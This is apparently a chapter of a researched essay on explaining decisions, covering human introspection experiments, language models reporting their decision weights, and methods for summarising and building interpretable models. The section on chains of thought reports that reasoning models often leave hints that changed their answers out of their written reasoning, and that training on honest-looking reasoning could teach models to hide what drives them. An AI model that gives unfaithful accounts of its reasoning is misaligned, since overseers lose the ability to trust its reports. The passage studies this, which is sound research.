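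The observers in the last column were included to test Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain themselves much as an outsider would. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices, tried to work out that person's weights and method, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Observers did fairly well on homes, but clearly worse than the participants themselves. So the participants knew something that an attentive outsider could not easily learn from their choices.

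The participants may have observed their own thinking, or they may have come to the experiment with true beliefs about themselves, such as that they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues doubt that such beliefs fully explain the participants' accuracy, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they admit that they can't rule this out. If we only want a global explanation, it doesn't matter how the participants knew, as long as they were right.

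### How far to trust a good report

Even if someone's stated weights correlate perfectly with their real ones, they may not predict that person's choices. Imagine that a man's real weights are 0.6 for size, 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.1 for quiet, and he reports 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Each is 0.3 too high, so the correlation is 1. He compares two homes with equally good kitchens, one better by 0.2 for size and the other by 0.5 for quiet. The bigger home scores higher on his real weights, by 0.12 to 0.05, but the quieter one scores higher on his stated weights, by 0.20 to 0.18. Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between stated and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.13 and 0.12 in the two studies of homes and 0.21 for films, which is small enough to make errors like this man's uncommon but not rare.

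Some of the accuracy was easy to achieve, because around half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute and only had to name it. Leaving them out, however, lowers the average correlation only a little.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. A table labelled every attribute that could matter, and the questionnaire asked about the same attributes. People don't get such a list outside the laboratory. The American judges who were less likely to detain well-groomed defendants could answer a questionnaire about charges and criminal records honestly and accurately without grooming ever coming up. Morris and colleagues expect more trouble with choices about other people, where we may prefer not to know our biases or not to admit them.

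Morris and colleagues' models assume that a person keeps the same weights and method for all 100 choices and that attributes don't interact. If someone cares about traffic only when the home has no garden, the models can't represent her policy, and she couldn't have described it on the questionnaire either. The researchers found no sign that participants strongly violated these assumptions. They regard their figures as lower bounds, because a badly fitting model makes an accurate report look wrong.

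Individuals also varied widely around the average, with some describing their choices almost perfectly and others doing worse than chance. Attention, reasoning ability, experience and how much insight people believed they had into themselves did not reliably predict who would be accurate. We therefore have to check each person's account against her choices, and once we have enough choices to do that, we also have enough to fit a formula to them.

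The experiments differ in the kind of influence they tested, as well as in whether they asked about a policy or a single choice. The stockings experiment looked at an influence that no shopper would suspect, while Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were in plain view and that anyone would accept as reasons for renting a home. Nisbett and Wilson said that people would be accurate about influences of the second kind, although the two researchers would not have expected observers to do so much worse. The results therefore don't establish that people know their policies better than their reasons for single choices. Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help to settle this, using subtle visual cues that can change how people weigh attributes. If people who had seen such cues could say how their choices had shifted, their accuracy would be hard to explain without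 introspection.

### Rules that people adopt in advance

So far people have described rules after making their choices. We can also ask them to state a rule first and then see whether they want to follow it.

In Halevy and Mayraz (2022), *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, participants divided a budget between shares in two, three or six imaginary companies. Each company had the same chance of winning, and participants earned money in proportion to their shares in the winner. Share prices varied, so buying only the cheapest shares gave the highest average payoff. Buying the same number of shares in every company was the safest option. Participants allocated the budget case by case in ten problems and designed a simple investment rule for ten others. They then chose which method to use for a final ten.

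Two-thirds chose the rule, even though they gave up some control because the software permitted only a limited range of rules. They don't seem to have chosen it to save effort, because it was no more popular with six companies than with two, although deciding case by case took longer with six. It was just as popular when they had to design a new rule from scratch.

Economists usually explain people's choices with a utility function, a formula that gives the highest score to the option the person chooses. Among participants who preferred to use a rule, 72% picked one that matches no simple utility function. For example, someone might follow the rule "Buy equal numbers of all shares that cost no more than twice the cheapest." When prices are close together, she buys equal numbers of everything, and an economist would infer that she can't bear any risk. When one company is far cheaper than the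 rest, she puts all her money into it, and the economist would infer that she doesn't mind risk at all, even though the same rule explains both choices.

These participants could state their policy for the last ten problems exactly because they had written it, and the software carried it out for them. People often fail when they have to follow a rule unaided, as Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, a study of 110 people, mostly students.

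Their experiment used six principles from the theory of rational choice, which economists call axioms. One is transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C. For each axiom, participants decided whether to have a choice between lotteries made for them according to the axiom or to make it themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. Depending on the axiom, between 82% and 90% chose to have it applied. Only about 10% accepted the opposite rules, such as preferring C to A in the case above, so participants weren't simply accepting any rule they were offered.

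Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. People broke an axiom 30% of the time if they had adopted it and 24% of the time if they had not, which is not a reliable difference. Sincerely endorsing a rule therefore did not predict whether a person's choices would follow it.

Finally, participants saw each conflict and could change the choice, drop the axiom, do both or change neither. In 47% of cases they changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they gave up the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices in that 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. In another 37% of cases, participants kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it.

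Someone can sincerely state a rule that describes the policy she would like to have rather than the one she follows. Seeing the conflict may lead her to follow the rule more closely. For example, an interviewer who says that she judges applicants only on their record, and then sees that she hasn't, may start to do so. Her statement would then be a better global explanation of her later appointments than of her earlier ones.

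### Language models that report their weights

A language model can also describe how it decides. Researchers can test its description more strictly than a person's because they can give the model a policy that they know exactly.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. (Adam Morris, who led the study of homes and films, was a coauthor.) They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each character had five weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100, for attributes such as floor space and ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training examples.

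The models learned the policies well. When they made new choices on the characters' behalf, the weights that best fitted those choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The researchers then trained the models further on correct answers to these questions for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

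The correlations in the table are between the weights a model reported and the weights that best fitted its choices. In the first row, copies of the models without any of this training tried to report the weights the trained models used.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that never saw the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
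| The same models after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New kinds of decision, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New kinds of decision, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The copies' failure shows that common sense about flats wasn't enough. Before GPT-4o was trained in reporting, the weights it reported accounted for 0.54², or 29%, of the variance in the weights it used. After the training, they accounted for 55%, which still left 45% unexplained.

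The last two rows cover decisions for which the models were given no special preferences. Plunkett and colleagues take the improvement there as a sign that the training made the models better at describing themselves in general. This improvement is weaker evidence than the rest of the table, because a model's untrained preferences about things such as breakfast cereal probably resemble most people's. A model could report these weights fairly well by stating what people usually like, and the training may have partly taught it to turn that knowledge into numbers.

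Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models to people, for whom the highest correlation they know of is about 0.80. The comparison is loose because the two figures are calculated differently. The human figure averages the correlations calculated separately for each person's nine weights, while the model's figure is a single correlation across 500 weights belonging to 100 characters. The people also had no training in reporting.

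The experiment did not establish that the models introspect either, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that training on the choices may also have given the models a tendency to describe those choices correctly. A model trained on 50 of Macbeth's purchases may have learned from them that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, the way an observer can learn a politician's priorities from his votes.

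Self-reports also have little practical use for these five-attribute choices, because anyone who can query the model can have it make 50 choices and estimate the weights by regression, as the researchers did. Reports would be valuable where no such check is possible, for example if a model could tell us about a motive it seldom acts on. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training on cases we can check will improve reports on cases we can't, but they tested the training only on reports of how models weigh attributes.

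### What a model writes before it answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an explanation, though a local one, since it accompanies a single answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Nisbett and Wilson found that shoppers favoured the stockings on the right but didn't mention position when they explained their choice. Researchers test language models in much the same way, by planting an influence and checking whether the model's explanation includes it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models some worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, and their plausible explanations left out the pattern.

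Newer models trained specifically to reason still often fail to mention what influenced their answers. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into their questions. In most settings, when a hint changed the model's answer, its written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint.

Anthropic researchers also found in 2025 that a model's description of its own process can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with that process. They asked one of the company's Claude models how it had added two numbers, and its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. When they traced the computation inside the model, they found that one pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. The model's answer closely fits Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because it was the standard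 explanation of how anyone adds numbers.

A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model solved a hard problem than of what led it to an easy answer. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiments with hints but made some of the hints hard to use, so that the model had to work something out before the hint helped. The models nearly always did this working in their written reasoning. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a long calculation.

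These results don't contradict the reported weights. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, studies of written reasoning mostly test whether a model mentions, unprompted, everything that influenced it, while they named the attributes and asked for a number. A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning might still report it when asked. The stockings and homes studies differ in the same way, which makes it equally hard to tell whether models are better at describing policies than single answers or only better at answering specific questions.

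Many researchers consider it dangerous to try to fix models' written reasoning by rewarding reasoning that looks honest, because a model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while still acting on something else. Plunkett and colleagues propose training models to report influences on their decisions that the researchers have measured independently, so that the reward depends on whether the report is accurate. This requires knowing the correct answer in advance, which nobody can yet do for most of what a large model does.

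## How is a trained model summarised as a whole?

Most models can't describe how they decide, and any description a model does give needs checking against its decisions. Researchers who want a global explanation therefore usually run the model on thousands of cases and summarise its outputs.

Summaries short enough to read often leave out how features interact. Summaries that state a complete rule may match the model only on the kinds of cases used to test them. For data in tables, developers can often avoid both problems by building a model that people can read in the first place.

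### One feature at a time

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model does when it loses the information in one feature. To measure the importance of income in the simplified loan model, we first record the model's accuracy. Then we shuffle the incomes, so that each applicant keeps her own debt but gets somebody else's income, and record the accuracy again. Suppose the model's decisions were all correct before the shuffle. Shuffling changes an applicant's income half of the time, and this changes the decision only if her debt is low, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling the debts has the same effect, so the two features are equally important. Permutation importance doesn't show whether a higher income or debt makes approval more or less likely.

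Shuffling works badly when features carry the same information. If a model uses both annual and monthly income, shuffling one can be partly offset by the other, so each looks less important than income really is. Shuffling also creates applicants whose monthly income doesn't match their annual income, and the training data may have included no one like them.

Partial dependence shows the direction of a feature's effect. We set every applicant's income to a low value and average the model's outputs, then repeat this with a high value. If a granted loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the averages are 0 and 0.5. For a feature with many values, we calculate an average for each value and draw a curve. But changing one feature this way can produce absurd cases. To plot how a model of house prices responds to size, we would have to value even studio flats in the city centre as if they had 300 square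 metres.

Accumulated local effects avoid most of these absurd cases by changing each home's size only slightly. We take the homes that have between 100 and 110 square metres, use the model to price each one at 100 and at 110, and average the difference. We repeat this for every other ten-square-metre range and add up the average differences to get a curve. Someone still has to choose the width of the ranges, and the method can't reliably separate the effects of size and location if the two are almost perfectly correlated.

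Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the players who earned it. In XAI they divide one prediction among the features. The successful loan applicant has high income and low debt. Before we know anything about her, we expect the model's average output, 0.25. Learning that her income is high raises the expected output to 0.5, and then learning that her debt is low raises it to 1, so income contributes 0.25 and debt 0.5. If we learn about the debt first, the contributions are swapped. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders, which gives 0.375 for each.

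That is a local explanation. To make it global, researchers usually drop the minus signs and average the values over many cases. In the loan model, both features get an average of 0.25.

### A rule that the averages miss

A lamp in a hallway with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose a model similarly outputs yes when exactly one of two features is present. Suppose also that each feature is present half of the time, independently of the other.

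Partial dependence is flat. If we make the first feature present in every case, the model outputs yes whenever the second is absent, and if we make the first absent, it outputs yes whenever the second is present. Each happens half of the time, so the average is 0.5 either way, and the same holds for the second feature. Accumulated local effects are also flat, because adding a feature changes as many outputs from no to yes as from yes to no.

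Shuffling the first feature changes its value in half of the cases, and every change reverses the model's answer, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance level. Permutation scores therefore correctly show that both features are essential, whereas someone who saw only the partial dependence plot would conclude that neither matters, and neither method shows when the model answers yes.

The table compares this model with two others that use the same features. All three are always right before the shuffle, and in each model the second feature gives the same results as the first.

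| The model answers yes when | Partial dependence, first feature absent | Partial dependence, first feature present | Accuracy after shuffling the first feature | Average size of Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one feature is present | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Both are present or both absent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Both are present (the loan rule) | 0 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 |

The first two models give opposite answers in every possible case, but each of these summaries is the same for both. The loan rule also has the same averaged Shapley values.

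The obvious remedy is a partial dependence plot that varies two features at once. It would show the model's answer for each of the four combinations, which is the full rule. But a model with twenty features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and plots of every pair could still miss a rule that depends on three features together. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, described a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg made a similar point about Shapley values. An extended version that also assigns credit to groups of features can recover a model exactly if the groups are as large as the model's largest interaction, but with many features, that means far too many groups for anyone to read.

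### A simpler model in place of the original

Unlike the averages, a surrogate can express a rule. To build one, researchers record the model's outputs, correct or not, for a set of cases. They then fit a short substitute to these outputs, usually a decision tree or a set of if-then rules. They measure its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the model's, on cases they didn't use for fitting.

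A two-level decision tree describes the exactly-one model perfectly. The first level splits cases by whether the first feature is present, the second level splits them by whether the second feature is present, and each of the four paths ends in the right answer. However, the software may not find this tree. Many programs build a tree one split at a time, choosing the split that most improves the predictions. Here, splitting on either feature doesn't help until the tree has already split on the other, so a program that stops when no split helps would return a tree with no splits, which matches the model half of the time.

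Some rules that are short in words are enormous as decision trees. Suppose a model with twenty features outputs yes when an odd number of them are present. A tree has to check all twenty features to determine the answer, so a perfect tree needs 2^20 leaves, more than a million. Failure to find a small tree therefore shows only that the model has no short explanation *as a tree*.

Researchers can also extract rules from the model itself when it consists of trees. Many models that companies use on tables of data are ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, turn every path through every tree into a rule. An ensemble of 100 trees, each six questions deep, gives up to 100 × 2^6 = 6,400 rules. Takemura and Inoue then measure properties of each rule, such as its length,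 its accuracy and the number of cases it covers, and use a logic program to select a small set that meets the user's requirements.

Every rule in the final set occurs in one of the trees. But the ensemble decides by combining all its trees, so the others can outvote the tree that a rule came from. Takemura and Inoue therefore claim that their rules imitate the model, not that they are formally correct. Some of their measures also compare a rule with the true outcomes instead of the model's outputs, so a rule that scores well may predict the true outcomes better than it predicts the model's outputs.

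### Adding up local explanations

Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, think that global rule sets fitted directly to a model's outputs are often too crude to be accurate or too complex to read. They propose starting with local explanations. For each case in a dataset, they would query the model on many similar cases and find a rule that explains the decision in that neighbourhood. They would then repeatedly merge similar rules until only a few are left.

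The proposal assumes that a model behaves simply near most cases and that similar cases have similar explanations. Pedreschi and colleagues defend both assumptions by arguing that a model whose behaviour was complicated everywhere would have memorised its training data and would do badly on new cases. This resembles the argument that people who can judge new cases must have learned some pattern, and it has the same weakness, because a model may behave simply near every case and still need thousands of different rules to describe it.

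Merging can also go wrong. One of their examples has two rules for refusing credit:

- Refuse if the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance is at most 300.
- Refuse if the credit balance is at most 300 and the checking balance is at most 200.

They combine these into one rule with an adjustable number *a* between 200 and 300: refuse if the credit balance is at most *a* and the checking balance is at most 500 − *a*. The merged rule is neater, and *a* might reflect something the model has learned about how the balances trade off. But with *a* set to 250, the merged rule covers an applicant with 250 in each account, whom neither original rule covers. Merging two correct local explanations has produced a new claim about the model, which someone needs to check by querying it.

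Merging achieves nothing with the exactly-one model. Each of the four combinations needs its own rule, because dropping a condition from any rule makes that rule false.

### Models that are their own explanation

A model that is simple enough to read doesn't need a summary. A rule list is the clearest example. For the loan model, the list is "If income is low, refuse. Otherwise, if debt is high, refuse. Otherwise, grant the loan." A computer applies the first rule that fits, and a person can do the same.

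Additive models allow more detail. The model gives each feature its own curve, reads off a score for each of the applicant's values and adds up the scores:

total score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + ...

A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In general the curves can bend, so risk might rise slowly with age until 60 and quickly after that. A reader can see everything the model does from one graph per feature. The best-known modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), builds the curves from many small decision trees.

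No additive model can represent the exactly-one rule, because the effect of each feature reverses when the other is present. The best such a model can do is score every case 0.5. EBMs can therefore also include terms for pairs of features, which readers can view as coloured maps. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports a typical error of 99.8 without pairs and 49.4 with them, presumably because the effect of the time of day depends on whether people are going to work. In three classification tasks, pairs made almost no difference to the EBM.

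Koike also argues that these models are often readable only in theory, because their curves and maps can have so many bumps and sudden jumps that an expert can't tell whether they make sense. The bicycle data have 13 features, which form 78 possible pairs. Koike's alternative allows only one smooth hill or valley per map and, in the main experiments, only 15 maps. Its error on the bicycle data was 66.0, better than an EBM without pairs but worse than one with them. Making the model easier to read reduced accuracy somewhat, even though Koike's model and the EBM both count as interpretable.

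According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), readable additive models can predict the same data about equally well and still have very different curves. Each model's curves explain that model correctly, but a reader who treats them as a discovery about the world might have drawn a different conclusion from an equally good model.

### The asthma rule

The standard argument for readable models is a story that Rich Caruana and colleagues told in 2015, which the magazine Nautilus recounts. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another method produced rules that people could read, and under one of those rules the hospital would have sent home patients who also had asthma.

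Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital's records fitted the rule that asthma lowers the risk. This was because the hospital put pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care, where they almost never developed severe complications. A model trained on these records would learn this rule, and anyone who used the model to decide who needed a bed would take away the care that had produced the good results.

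The rule described both the model and the records correctly, so a high fidelity score would not have revealed the problem. Somebody noticed the danger because the rule was in plain language and doctors know about asthma.

Caruana and colleagues concluded that the neural networks had surely learned the same thing. This is plausible because both methods used the same records, but the rules were a separate model, not a surrogate for the networks. To confirm it, someone would have to compare a network's predictions for patients who differ only in whether they have asthma. With an additive model, a doctor can look up the term for asthma and remove it, as Caruana and colleagues recommended.

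### Does a readable model predict worse?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, generalised from such cases in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, we could use the explanation instead of the model. If it doesn't match perfectly, it will sometimes mislead people about decisions that affect their health or freedom. She concludes that for important decisions we should use a model that needs no separate explanation.

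Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. She criticises a well-known DARPA chart, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain, for showing no actual data. She thinks such a trade-off is unusual when the features are meaningful, as they are in a table of patients' ages and test results, and that belief in it has discouraged researchers from trying to build readable models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) more cautiously recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much accuracy a complex one adds. It cites an older comparison by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

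Recent comparisons on tabular data partly support Rudin. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 classification datasets. It scores each method by the chance that its model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBM averaged 0.9188, and the tree ensembles LightGBM and XGBoost averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. Part of EBM's lead comes from 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, all three methods average about 0.91, so EBM's readability reduced performance by practically nothing. The more compact rule-based models did slightly worse.

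*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, is less favourable to EBM. It compares methods on 51 real datasets chosen from more than a thousand candidates, and many of the methods were set up with their developers' help. It ranks them by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. EBM scored 1,292, LightGBM 1,532 and the best neural network 1,569, so we should expect EBM to beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. EBM did much better than linear models (919) and somewhat better than random forests (1,201), a popular kind of tree ensemble.

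However, Elo doesn't account for the size of each win, so a method can score poorly by losing often, even if the margins are tiny. Erickson and colleagues also report how far each method's error is from the best. On average, the best method for a dataset had an error 14.4% lower than EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

Since then the strongest competitors have changed. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 entries on the same 51 datasets.

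| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Best method's error is lower by | Elo, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabAbax, a foundation model | 1,676 | 11.1% | 2,024 |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,515 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 435 |

The ratings in this list aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, because they depend on which methods take part. But the list shows that much of EBM's distance from the best method has nothing to do with readability, since LightGBM is almost as far behind and isn't readable. The list also helps to explain why the two comparisons disagree. EBM trails LightGBM by much more in regression, where models predict a quantity, than in classification, and the study of 40 datasets tested only classification.

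Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, the best methods were usually EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. In classification, no method was consistently best. Methods designed to keep models small took considerably longer to train.

On tabular data, readable models thus often lose little or no accuracy, but the loss depends on the task. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do worst where the outcome depends on interactions among many features. Some users accept a loss. Nautilus describes an insurance company that chose a rule-based model over a more accurate neural network because its staff could relate to the rules, even though every percentage point mattered to the company.

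Text and images are harder to summarise. A curve for each pixel would not help a reader, because a single pixel means nothing alone and the same cat can appear anywhere in the picture. Rudin claims that even in computer vision, *some* forms of interpretability are possible without a loss of accuracy. In one approach, a network detects concepts that people have named, such as "striped" or "has a long beak", and a simple formula combines them. In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues reported that language models built in this way could compete with ordinary ones at classifying text. Only the last step of such a model is interpretable, because people can read the formula but not the network that detects the concepts.

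### Accurate on familiar cases, wrong on new ones

For most text and image models, then, people have to rely on simplified versions. A simplified version may match the model almost perfectly in tests but fail when the inputs change.

This can easily happen with the exactly-one model. Suppose the second feature is absent in 99% of a company's records. The surrogate "yes when the first feature is present" matches the model on those 99%, because the two agree whenever the second feature is absent. If the company then starts serving a population in which half the customers have the second feature, fidelity drops to 50%, even though neither the model nor the surrogate has changed. If all the customers have it, the surrogate is always wrong.

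Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the same problem in real networks. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open, possibly many positions earlier. They then simplified part of the network's internal calculation using methods common in research on networks. One method kept only the few directions in which the network's internal numbers varied most across 1,000 training examples.

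With four of these dimensions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original still closed the brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Anyone who studied only the simplified network would have thought the original had learned much less than it had.

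Another simplification, which forced the network to attend to a single earlier bracket instead of several, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new patterns too, which the first simplification did not. But on strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version was slightly more accurate, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the model.

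Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained to predict the next character in Java programs. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component left 75% of those predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable gap, so it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

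One likely reason is that a simplification keeps what varies most in familiar data, which may not be what the model needs for unusual cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest dimensions of its internal activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four dimensions.

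These experiments used small networks, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. They note that neuroscientists have run into a similar problem with living cells. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids as test images, which could not have revealed that some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background.

A fidelity score means little without a description of the cases it was measured on. "The rules match the model 99% of the time" might refer to last year's applicants, the records used to fit the rules, or artificial cases made by shuffling features, and the figure could be very different for next year's applicants. A useful report would give the score as "99% on 10,000 applications from last year that we did not use for fitting", with separate figures for small groups and for deliberately unusual cases.

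Even then, nobody can test an explanation on kinds of cases that nobody has thought of. A readable model has an advantage here because anyone can work out from the model what it will decide about an unfamiliar case, even if that decision is terrible.

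## What do the theorems say about local and global explanation?

When a surrogate fits a model badly, we can't tell from the failure whether a better surrogate exists. A proof can settle this for models and explanations that meet its assumptions.

Researchers have proved that most conceivable decision policies have no short, accurate description, and that the usual explanations of one decision may contain very little information about a complicated model's other decisions. These results don't establish that trained models resemble most conceivable policies.

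### What one explanation reveals about other decisions

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conjecture that only simple models have useful local explanations for all their decisions. To prove a version of this, they need a definition of "useful" that excludes perfectly faithful but uninformative explanations, such as "The model refused you because its output was a refusal."

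Their definition of an informative explanation starts from what we already know about the model. Suppose we know that the model belongs to some class F of functions, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. We then learn its output for a case x₀ and rule out every function in F that gives a different output, which leaves the class F_predict. Next we receive an explanation of that output and rule out every remaining function for which the explanation would be wrong, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

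Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. We draw n cases at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that matches the labels best. Its score is

(1/n) × (σ₁f(x₁) + σ₂f(x₂) + ... + σₙf(xₙ)),

where the σs are the labels and f's outputs lie between −1 and 1. The complexity of the class is the average of this best score over many draws. A class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A class with only one function in it has a complexity of 0, because coin tosses agree with that function as often as they disagree.

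A gradient explanation, for example, gives the slope of the model's output at x₀, meaning how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Suppose we know that a model with one feature is linear, that its output at x = 1 is 0.5, and that its slope there is 0.2. Then the model must be 0.2x + 0.3, so the local explanation is enough to determine the output for every x.

If the model could be any differentiable function, its slope at one point may be due to a tiny wiggle. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function never changes its output by more than 0.001, but it raises the slope at x = 0 by 10.

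The proof that gradients are uninformative here uses the same idea. We take n random cases with coin-toss labels and let g be the function in F_predict that matches the labels best. The slope of g at x₀ probably differs from the one the explanation gives, so we bend g in a neighbourhood of x₀ until the two agree. None of the random cases will fall exactly on x₀, so we can make the neighbourhood small enough to miss them all. The bent function belongs to F_explain and matches the labels exactly as well as g did. Since we can do this for every draw, F_explain is as complex as F_predict.

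The trick fails if slopes can change only gradually. Bending g then also changes its output for cases some distance away, so g can no longer match every set of labels it could match before. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative under this assumption.

They prove similar results for three other kinds of explanation: Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £20,000", together with the share of the cases it covers that get the same decision. A counterfactual is a case that gets the opposite decision.

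| Explanation of one decision | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if we know that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slopes that change gradually |
| Shapley values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

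The proofs assume that numerical features are spread continuously over their range and that the explanations are computed without error. Some results in the last column also require a large enough n.

The result for Shapley values is the most surprising, because these values depend on the model's behaviour across much of the input space, not just near x₀. Yet a deep tree can fit any n labels with leaves so small that the Shapley values at x₀ need not change. The same is true even of additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged. For these models, the Shapley values give each feature's contribution exactly, but only at x₀.

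Explanations become informative again if they are true of a whole region. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, because it fixes every decision in the region it covers. So is a counterfactual with a guarantee that no closer case gets the opposite decision, although the programs people use look for a nearby counterfactual and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. A gradient becomes more useful when the developer also states how much it can vary within a given distance of x₀.

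"Not informative" is a technical term, and we can still learn something about a model from an explanation that is not informative in this sense. Suppose the anchor "income below £20,000" covers people whom the model refuses 99% of the time. If the model could be a tree of any depth, this anchor is not informative, because a deep enough tree can match any n labels and still refuse 99% of that group. Yet anyone who predicts a refusal for a random member of the group will be right 99% of the time. Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its average output. In the loan example, the successful applicant's two values of 0.375 add up to 0.75, so the model must approve a quarter of all applicants. We can't deduce from such explanations how the model will treat any particular other applicant, but Günther and colleagues go too far when they write that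 nobody can deduce anything tangible from them.

Günther and colleagues write, without proving it, that if each local explanation is uninformative, any number of them will be too. This can't be true of every kind of explanation. For example, when two switches control a hallway lamp, we can't tell whether the lamp is on from the position of one switch, but we can from the positions of both.

### Which features settle a decision?

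Even when a good explanation exists, a computer may need far too long to find it. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how hard it is to compute local and global explanations of models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output.

The main example is the sufficient feature set. A set is globally sufficient if any two applicants with the same values for those features get the same decision. In the loan example, only income and debt together meet this condition.

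One decision can have a huge number of minimal sufficient sets, which are sets of features that guarantee the decision but would not if any feature were removed. Suppose a model approves everyone who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria, and an applicant meets all 20. Her approval is guaranteed by any 10 of the criteria but not by fewer, so it has 184,756 equally short explanations.

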